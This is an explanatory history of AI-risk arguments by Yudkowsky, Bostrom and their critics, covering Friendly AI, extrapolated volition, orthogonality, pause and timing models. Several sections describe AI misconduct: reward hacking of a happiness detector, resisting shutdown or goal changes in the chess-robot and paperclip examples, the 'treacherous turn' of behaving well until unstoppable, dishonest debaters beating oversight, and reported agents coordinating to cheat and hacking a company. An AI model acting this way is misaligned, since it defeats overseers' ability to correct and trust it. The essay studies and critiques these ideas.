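At the Extropians' reunion in January 2026, Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Almost thirty years earlier, when he was seventeen, he had wanted it built as soon as possible. In between, he wrote much of the early literature on how to give a machine good goals and gradually concluded that nobody knew how.

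### The case for hurrying

Yudkowsky owed his choice of career to Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of September 1998, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he had published *Staring into the Singularity*. In *Sites*, the email announcing the essay on 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) thought it would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

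The essay begins with arithmetic like Solomonoff's, in which the researchers are programs and so work faster as their computers get faster. Yudkowsky also considered the harm of waiting. About 150,000 people died every day, and he believed superintelligence could end death, hunger and disease.

He called this meaning of life "interim" because he did not claim to know the real one. He reasoned that if anything is truly worth doing, a superintelligence is more likely than people to find out what it is, and if nothing is, no choice can be a mistake, including building a superintelligence. His early designs therefore gave the machine no fixed purpose except to discover what was worth doing.

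This reasoning assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind will find the right goals and then pursue them, a premise Yudkowsky later dropped. Pursuing the right goals does not follow from finding them. A machine might work out exactly what people mean by "right" and have no wish to do it, much as a historian can understand a crusader without wanting to join a crusade. The other half of the argument fails too, because people would still rather not die even if nothing were objectively worth doing. But while Yudkowsky held the premise, it made sense for him to say in 1999 that his first allegiance was not to humanity, because he would have expected people to be wrong wherever they disagreed with the machines.

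Yudkowsky spent these years planning how to reach the singularity. In the 1996 email, he had called it futile to discuss life after the singularity, but *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered "a series of educated guesses" about it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources he thought necessary and proposed an institution to do the work. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the plan was already obsolete.

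### Creating Friendly AI

In 2001 the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for the goals of a seed AI, a first program able to understand and improve its own design. He argued that people wrongly expect such a machine to resent orders or crave power because they imagine it as a person. Humans have those feelings because they evolved in competition with one another, and a designed mind would lack them unless somebody put them in. He therefore saw little use in restraints meant to hold down a rebellious machine, and thought its designers had already failed if it wanted to rebel.

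The design has three main features:

1. Friendliness is the machine's only ultimate goal. It values everything else, including its own survival and self-improvement, only as a means to that goal.
2. The machine treats its current description of friendliness as a hypothesis that may be wrong, and what the programmers tell it as evidence.
3. The machine also considers why the programmers said what they did, so it can detect their slips and biases.

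Suppose the programmers tell a machine that people value honesty, but forget to make an exception for surprise parties. If honesty is a fixed goal, the machine will reveal every party and resist any attempt to add the exception, because that would make it less honest. A machine of Yudkowsky's design would treat the original instruction as an incomplete report of what people value, and would accept the correction.

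Yudkowsky thought that a friendly machine would stay friendly while it rewrote itself, just as Gandhi, who did not want to kill, would have refused a pill that made him want to. But this reasoning also applies to bad goals, since a murderer might refuse a pill that made him gentle. If the designers made an error in the part of the machine that accepts corrections, the machine would have the same reason to protect the error. Nobody knew how to write a program that treats its goals as hypotheses, and Yudkowsky had not yet said what the hypotheses were about.

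### Coherent extrapolated volition

His proposed answer, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was that the machine should predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish to be, and should act only where those predicted wishes agree. He did not want it to obey its programmers or follow a list of moral rules, because a list written in an earlier century would contain things that people now find appalling.

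The idea is simple for a single person. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred would give him box B.

A village of ten people shows how it would work for a group. Nine of them want to dig a well in the square, and one wants it on the hill. The water under the square contains arsenic, which nobody can taste. If they knew this, all ten would choose the hill, so that is their extrapolated wish. The villagers also disagree about their annual bullfight. Even after learning everything relevant and thinking about it for years, six would abolish it and four would keep it. Their wishes do not converge, so the machine should leave the bullfight alone.

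Yudkowsky did not say how much agreement is enough. He thought people should need less agreement to prevent the machine from doing something than to have it act, and he wanted the machine to be cautious where its predictions were uncertain. But these principles don't settle what it should do if eight villagers out of ten would abolish the bullfight. Eight billion people will hardly ever be unanimous, so the threshold largely determines whether the machine transforms the world or does nothing, and somebody has to set it before the machine starts. The extrapolated villagers can't choose it themselves, because the machine would need a threshold to determine what they had chosen. The result may also depend on the order in which people learn things. A villager who hears about the bull's pain before the festival's history may reach a different view from one who hears about the history first.

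Yudkowsky included everyone partly so that people would have no reason to fight over who programs the machine. He soon considered the 2004 text out of date. He later advised against trying anything so ambitious with the first superintelligence, because it would require almost perfect control of the machine's goals.

### Why a mind need not resemble ours

In his 2008 writings, Yudkowsky argued against a premise he had once relied on, that any intelligent machine would see the appeal of kindness. In a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited, he compared this premise to the mistake behind old science fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that an alien would find her attractive, as though attractiveness belonged to the woman and had nothing to do with the brain of the man looking at her.

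He also argued from the number of possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are two to the power of a trillion possible minds, and a claim about all of them, such as "every intelligent mind values life", has that many chances to be false. He argued that no moral argument could persuade them all, because for any program that accepts an argument, someone could write another that rejects it.

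His other main claim was that human values are complex. Evolution gave people many desires that do not all follow from a single one, including love, curiosity, fairness and a dislike of repetition, and he thought a future that left out even one of them might be worthless. In early 2009 he used boredom as an example. A machine that understood every other human value might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Bostrom's paperclip maker is the better-known illustration of a mind with an alien goal, but Yudkowsky's example is more troubling because the machine's designers got nearly everything right.

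The counting argument refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good values. It is much weaker evidence about the minds that engineers are likely to build, because engineers don't choose minds at random. They now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which might make those models more humanlike than a typical mind in Yudkowsky's collection. The boredom example also depends on the assumption that the machine pursues its goal to the limit and cannot be corrected.

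### The exchange with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a mistaken design came from Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then "hard-wire" what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as innate values, so that human happiness would serve as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

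In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. He argued that the machine would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. In a draft of his book chapter that he circulated in 2006, he changed the mannequins to molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He wrote that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. He argued that even those networks could learn to tell a smiley face from a human one, and that newer systems were already identifying individuals in surveillance video. He also found Yudkowsky's example contradictory, because it required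 a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to see a difference obvious to any person.

Yudkowsky answered that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published his in a quotable form. He illustrated the problem with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army network trained to detect tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky said that a network the size of a planet would have made the same error, because both rules fitted the photographs equally well. Hibbard had by then suggested that people could confirm or correct the machine's idea of happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine might build tiny loudspeakers that played the words "Yes! Good job!"

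Yudkowsky maintained that this was a general problem with learning from examples and rewards. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and had only described primitive systems that failed in trivial ways. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2008 in *Magical Categories*, where he pointed out that Hibbard's proposal had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and was not a straw man.

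Hibbard was right that a machine able to rebuild the galaxy could tell a mannequin from a person, but that ability would not make it prefer the person. If engineers fix a happiness detector as the source of reward, the machine will use its intelligence to get high scores from the detector, even if it can tell that the detector is wrong. Hibbard's best defence is that the detector would be very good, but it would have to withstand objects that a superintelligence had designed to fool it, which is a far harder test than surveillance video. Yudkowsky showed that the proposal could fail in this way, but he treated this as proof that it would.

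Hibbard kept revising the proposal, and by 2008 he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) explained that the original column was mainly about the politics of safe AI and described the technical solution only informally. He thought society should allow a mind to have far greater intelligence than normal only if it valued the satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

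### Yudkowsky's account of the change

Yudkowsky described his reversal in a series of blog posts in the autumn of 2008, writing about his younger selves as if they were different people. He dated his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. He still believed that a superintelligence would do what was right, but he began to work on friendliness as a precaution.

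As he worked out the details, he learned how easily a design could go wrong. He says he retreated slowly, each time admitting that the danger was a little more likely but not that he had been mistaken. He did not accept until after *Creating Friendly AI* that his earlier plans might have destroyed the world if they had worked. He concluded that not knowing of any specific danger had been no excuse for going ahead, and that he should have waited until he knew the plan was safe.

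This account calls for some caution because he wrote it eight years after the first doubt, to teach his readers how clever people defend bad ideas, and the story fits that lesson very well. He also gives most of the credit to his own thinking, although people on the Extropians' list had complained in 1999 that AI enthusiasts did not have humanity's interests at heart. Texts from the time confirm that he wanted to hasten superintelligence in 1996 and was designing safeguards by 2001, but his own account is the only evidence for the private doubt of 2000.

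The institute's purpose changed as Yudkowsky's views did. He had first proposed it as a way to reach the singularity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

For years Yudkowsky hoped that a small group of researchers would solve the alignment problem before anyone built a superintelligence. In April 2022 he announced that he no longer expected this, and in June he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for his pessimism. One is that engineers usually improve a design by studying its failures, but nobody would survive to study the first serious failure of a superintelligence. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time a machine is powerful enough to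 take over, and researchers can test them beforehand only on weaker machines. This is more worrying if the jump in ability is sudden, as Yudkowsky had predicted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as the institute was by then called, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The argument goes roughly like this:

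1. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its answers score well, and nobody can read the goals off the numbers.
2. Many different sets of goals would produce good scores in training, and training does not pick out the one the developers had in mind.
3. When the AI becomes more capable and has new options, its goals lead it to do things that nobody wanted.
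4. A superintelligence pursuing such goals would take the resources that people need to live, and people would lose any fight to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People acquired a taste for sweet food and an interest in sex, which once helped them have descendants. They now buy calorie-free artificial sweeteners and use contraception. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for would not have predicted either.

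The argument also requires machines to get far beyond human ability, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues at length that they can. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, while a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. This is good evidence that machines need not stop at the human level, but it is a poor guide to how quickly they would improve at politics or running a factory, because Go's fixed rules and unambiguous winner made practice unusually easy. Yudkowsky and Soares both helped write the text, which was independent of the book (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

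### The proposed halt

In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and written that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal. If a country outside the treaty they propose built a large data centre, the members would first demand that it stop, and then resort to sabotage or bombing.

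Yudkowsky's supporters say that any strictly enforced treaty ultimately relies on force, and that governments have sometimes threatened or invaded countries over nuclear and biological weapons. His critics answer that such attacks are very rare, and that bombing a country for building computers would violate its sovereignty much more seriously than ordinary enforcement does. A country that never signed the treaty would not have broken it. Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on how likely extinction is without the treaty, and on whether the threat of force would stop the work or drive it into hiding, as Kurzweil expected Joy's proposed relinquishment to do.

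Yudkowsky wants people to use the time to make humans more intelligent, and then let the enhanced humans work on alignment, rather than try to find a clever theory of alignment themselves. He was interested in enhancement early on. The 1996 email also announced *Algernon's Law*, a guide to enhancing intelligence. It was based on the rule that any simple improvement to the human mind must carry an evolutionary disadvantage, since otherwise evolution would probably have made it already. People might accept some of these disadvantages, such as having fewer children. Some critics consider the plan no better than the AI companies' intention to have AI systems do the alignment research. An important difference is that enhanced humans would start with human values, though Vinge had warned that those values were shaped by millions of years of rivalry.

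### Critics of the book

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company that aims to automate work, complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that they found "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with long parables. One reader replied that an argument about the future can be sound without experiments, and that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in an experiment, sceptics call the experiment artificial. Another defender suggested in *The title is reasonable* that many people who reject the book's title have never really imagined an AI that could outmanoeuvre all of humanity.

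These replies are fair about the fourth step, since nobody can run that experiment. But how far an AI's goals stray from its developers' intentions can be studied in real systems, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic and published in November 2025, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". Asked to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of an average person, evhub thought it would be close and would probably pick Claude. These judgments describe models far closer to their developers' intentions than an AI that makes molecular smiley faces, though evhub remained very worried about later models.

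Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien (2026) discussed that summer's events at OpenAI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay for the first anniversary of the book of the same name. Groups of AI agents had got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and hacked another company. These events support the claim that training produces behaviour nobody chose, because OpenAI did not ask for any of this. They do not show whether the behaviour would persist in a superintelligence or lead to extinction.

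The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) raised a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepted that an AI's motives might be alien but argued that it could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A tax inspector might do honest audits even if her tastes would make her a dreadful ruler of the universe. Similarly, people could use AI systems with strange motives for bounded work, above all making the next generation of AI safer, as long as the systems did not turn on them in the situations the systems actually encountered.

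This weakens the link between the 2008 arguments and extinction, because a machine's values need not be perfect if nobody gives it control of the future. Yudkowsky's point about the first try still applies to the first situation in which the machine could seize power and get away with it. Carlsmith's plan depends on the machine following instructions in that situation as it did in safer ones, and Yudkowsky expects that it won't.

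### The debate with Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving has spent much of his career on that problem. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and then co-founded Resolution, which studies how to align superintelligence. In August 2026 he and Yudkowsky debated for ninety minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), the debate began with each man stating beliefs he suspected the other would reject, while the other held a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", Irving held his hand high.

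Irving is not optimistic about the danger itself. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he had said that a misaligned superintelligence would want to gather power and preserve itself. He reasoned that planning means choosing intermediate goals that serve a long-term one, and that developers train their models hard to do this. He also argued that models trained on week-long tasks could learn to carry out a takeover lasting years, because a model could spend one week writing the plan and then complete it in steps of a week or less.

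Irving also distrusts the hope that good behaviour will carry over to more capable models, which he remembers Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, sketching on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. In about 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Today's models generalise better, but he thinks that could change once they pass human level, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding.

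The companies plan to train models to have a good character, use them to help supervise their successors, and watch them closely for signs of trouble. Irving thinks this "could work", though nobody has a strong argument that it will. He disagrees with Yudkowsky because he regards the remaining difficulties as research problems that people can define and study in advance. Researchers can experiment on the most advanced models, design small experiments that reproduce a difficulty expected later, or write a mathematical model of a superintelligence and try to prove that a method of supervision would control it. He admits that no current method passes that last test. But there are many possible methods, and the companies could decide which to try if researchers proved that one fails where another succeeds.

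His main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested the idea by having people argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but she could not find a way to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the error was.

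Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the honest debater has time to check 50. She has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error. If she doesn't find it, she can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a liar could say the same about a true argument of equal length. The judge must therefore either accept false arguments of this length or reject true ones. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because a superintelligence can produce arguments too long for another superintelligence to check.

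Irving says there is still no good solution. The history of these experiments could support either man. Barnes's quick early progress suggests that researchers can find and repair flaws before they meet a superintelligence, but they have been unable to fix the last flaw for years. But Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions, and a mathematical solution would not refute it if companies were too rushed to use it. Irving shares some of that worry. When the interviewer asked him when to slow down, he said "Now", and added that the right time had probably already passed. He thought any one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough.

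## Nick Bostrom: existential risk, the case for caution and the cost of delay, 1997 to 2026

Irving wanted AI companies to slow down. In the same year Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known, published a paper arguing that existing people could lose more years of life from a long delay than they gained. He had argued since 2003 that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an extremely long wait. He reached both conclusions with fairly simple arithmetic, and they differ mainly because he counted different people's lives.

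The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute until Oxford closed it in 2024, a year after a racist email he had sent in the 1990s became public (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

### An estimate and a definition

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), written while he was a doctoral student, Bostrom set out the case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. He took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second as a low estimate of the brain's computing power. His high estimate, about 10¹⁷, came from counting the signals passing through every connection between neurons. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 performed about 1.5 trillion operations per second. Sixteen doublings would bring that to about the high estimate, so at one doubling every twelve to eighteen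 months the hardware would be ready between about 2014 and 2022. He expected the software to come from copying the way the brain learns, but he had no comparable measure of progress there.

Four years later, in *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined existential risk as researchers still do. The definition covers permanent stagnation as well as extinction, so a permanent ban on advanced technology might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. One of the extinction scenarios he listed was a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He also warned that people could not deal with such risks by trial and error.

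### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived a hundred years, every second of delay would mean about thirty trillion fewer lives.

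Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. The stars will last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes less than a billionth of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If a civilisation could last a billion years, reducing its risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, one per cent of that time, or ten million years. By this reckoning, it would be worth waiting up to ten million years to make superintelligence one percentage point safer.

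This result depends on the ethical premise that a life somebody might live in the distant future counts as much as the life of somebody alive today. Philosophers call this an impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides. The ten-million-year wait is then a terrible choice, because everyone it was meant to protect would die of old age near the start.

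The calculation also leaves out the danger of waiting. If wars, plagues and new weapons carry a combined 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, a ten-year delay cancels the percentage point it was meant to gain. Bostrom was aware of this, and even at his most cautious he did not argue for a permanent halt. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he asked whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He reasoned that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology, and concluded that the total risk would probably be lowest if people built one "with great care, as soon as possible".

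### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

Bostrom set out two theses about the goals of intelligent machines in a 2012 paper and made them central to *Superintelligence* (2014).

The first is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a mind can use those skills to cure malaria or to count blades of grass. The qualification "more or less" is needed because a very simple program could not represent a complicated goal. The thesis does not show what kind of mind engineers are likely to build, and neither does Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds.

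The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Most of the credit belongs to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* began with a chess-playing robot. Its only goal is to win games. It can't win if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If somebody changes its goal to playing draughts, it will win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would help it play better, and money to buy them. Omohundro concluded that without careful design even this robot might break into other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

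This supplied the reason missing from Good's 1970 story, in which a machine schemes to stay switched on. The robot keeps itself running because it can't win games otherwise, not because it fears death or loves power. Bostrom's own list included survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He noted exceptions, such as a machine that might accept being switched off if it expected a better machine to carry on its work.

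The argument is strongest for a machine that plans far ahead and always prefers more of whatever it pursues. A program whose only goal is to win the current game within the hour gains little by acquiring money. The number of real systems that resemble Omohundro's robot will depend on what developers train them to do, and developers have a commercial reason to train them for long, open-ended tasks.

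Bostrom's famous example is a machine that makes paperclips. Its owner tells it to make as many as possible. At first it runs the factory well, and everyone is pleased. As it becomes more capable, it works out that the owner would stop it once the warehouses were full, so it makes sure that the owner can't. It then converts the Earth, and later much of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories, though it neither misunderstands its instructions nor hates anyone. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said in 2026 that they may have thought of the example first.

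Bostrom argued that even a request for exactly a million paperclips could go wrong, because the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted them correctly. If its only aim is to maximise the probability of having met the target, it always gains something by building another device to check. Telling it to stop at 99 per cent confidence would help, but only if the designers had thought of this and had made the machine seek an acceptable result instead of the best one. The example shows how an innocent instruction can go wrong, but it does not show that every instruction will.

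### From a head start to catastrophe

In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that he had several aims for the 2014 book. He wanted people to recognise that success in AI would be "arguably the most important event in all of human history" and might threaten their existence, and he wanted to make some progress on the problem himself. The book's central argument runs roughly as follows:

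1. A machine's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further.
2. Once the machine does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the skill applied to the next. If the difficulty does not rise too quickly, the machine goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a short time.
3. The project that gets there first may therefore gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to control the world.
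4. By the orthogonality thesis, the machine need not have good goals, and simple, pointless goals are easier to program than human values.
5. By instrumental convergence, a machine with such a goal has reasons to take control of resources that people need, and to stop people from interfering.

The second step depends, as Good's and Solomonoff's arguments did, on how quickly further improvements become harder. The third step depends on the second. If one laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence almost six months before anyone else. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival remains close behind throughout, and neither may ever be able to dominate the other. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. A lead that short is decisive only if the takeoff is very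 fast. A slower takeoff could still be dangerous, because several machines could take resources from people, but anyone making the argument would then have to explain how humans lose control to competing systems.

Bostrom also explained why testing might not reveal the danger. A machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its developers will release it only if they trust it. It can turn on them once they can no longer stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a friendly machine and a patient hostile one would behave the same way. The problem is less severe if researchers can observe a machine's reasoning as well as its behaviour, or if weaker machines try to deceive their developers too early and get caught.

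Bostrom described catastrophe as the default outcome, and much of the rest of the book is about how careful work might prevent it. Developers might limit what a machine can do, for example by confining it, or try to shape its goals. He doubted that confinement would work for long.

### Cegłowski's objections

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's book in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, and published the text that year on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He began with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. The comparison arguably helps Bostrom, since nobody knows the laws that would allow a similar calculation for superintelligence.

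Several of Cegłowski's objections questioned how much power intelligence gives. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat but, if he had owned one, could not have forced it into a carrier. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were ruining farmers' crops, and failed to stop them. Cegłowski also recalled a brilliant roommate who preferred lying about to taking over the world. He argued that a complex mind would have complex motives, so a machine clever enough to conquer the planet might question the point of paperclips or write poems about them instead of making them.

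The animal examples are funny but misleading. One man may fail to catch a cat, but people collectively decide where cats live, whether they breed and when a vet puts them down. The emus of 1932 survived a brief, half-hearted campaign, but hunters had wiped out the smaller emus of King Island more than a century earlier without trying to. A machine that could copy itself and use human institutions would be more like humanity as a whole than like Hawking alone with the cat.

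Cegłowski's example of the lazy roommate shows that intelligence does not always bring ambition, as the orthogonality thesis also implies. But companies will not pay much for a machine that does little, and they will keep training it until it gets things done. His point about complex motives is stronger. Today's language models are poorly described as having a single simple goal, which makes a literal paperclip maker less likely. But a machine with complicated goals could still be dangerous, because it may need resources and have reason to avoid interference.

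Cegłowski also argued that the idea attracts people who want to feel important, and that it works like a religion with a coming god. These points may explain why some people find the argument appealing, but they do not show that any step in it is false.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In early 2026 Bostrom turned to what people lose by waiting to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), he objected to comparing its development to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe, while people who don't build superintelligence will still die. He noted that about 170,000 people die every day. He preferred to compare the choice to that of a heart patient who may die in a dangerous operation but will die of the disease without it. The patient might find a better surgeon by waiting, but might also have a heart attack first.

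He deliberately took the person-affecting view, counting only people now alive. He also set aside considerations he called "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation.

The simplest version compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom assumed that people now alive have forty years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the chance that the machine immediately kills everyone is *x*, then building it increases life expectancy when

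(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only twenty years, so that people could expect sixty instead of forty, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If those years were also twice as good as present ones, it would rise to 67 per cent.

The calculation assumes that everyone would receive the treatment, though the owners of the machine might keep it for themselves or sell it only to the rich. It also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom acknowledged that few people value their lives that way. Most would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

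### How long to wait

People can also build the machine later, once safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's next model, about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting, while the risk of catastrophe falls each year by a fixed percentage of its current level. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs that year's deaths.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting reduces it by five percentage points, which easily justifies the deaths. As the risk shrinks, so does the yearly improvement. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

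(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). This comes to 19 per cent, which the research would reach after a little over nine years. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
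|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress. If research is very fast, people don't have to wait long for it, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

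Bostrom then added complications, some of which reverse individual results. For example, with a 50 per cent risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice becomes never to launch. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. He advised readers not to attach much importance to the exact numbers.

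Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which the rate of safety progress changes. Before anyone has a machine capable of becoming a superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expected safety progress to be rapid at first, then to slow as returns diminished. His strategy, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", was to develop the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully.

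The length of the pause depends largely on how long Bostrom assumed each period of progress would last. He assumed very rapid progress for 0.3 years, fairly rapid progress for another year, and moderate progress for five more. In his main table of results for this model, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly when one of these periods ends. Nobody knows how long the very rapid progress will last, and if it lasted five years instead of a few months, the best pause would be much longer.

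The risk left after the pause can also be large. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best choice is to wait 1.3 years before using the machine. If the chance that it kills everybody is 50 per cent when it first exists, that pause reduces the chance to about 26 per cent, and anyone following the model would then use it.

Bostrom thought a pause could backfire. It might come too early, drive research into secret or military programmes, let computing power build up until progress resumes explosively, or become permanent. He preferred that a leading company pause and use its lead for safety work, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. This is far less than the enforced treaty Yudkowsky wants. It requires a company with a long enough lead, and judging by Bostrom's own description of the race, there may not be one.

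### Häggström and other critics

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who names Bostrom among his greatest influences on his thinking about AI, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He accepted that superintelligence could extend life enormously, and he noted that Bostrom still thought it might cause extinction and still did not welcome the replacement of humanity. He objected to what the paper's calculation leaves out.

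The paper gives no weight to future generations, although many people now alive care about them. It measures people's welfare in years of life and mostly ignores their other preferences. Häggström thought ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live a thousand years. The paper also does not address consent. He thought a solid majority of people should have to agree, but not everyone on Earth, since that would amount to a ban. This objection weakens the comparison with surgery, because a heart patient chooses to risk only his own life, while a laboratory that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused, including children.

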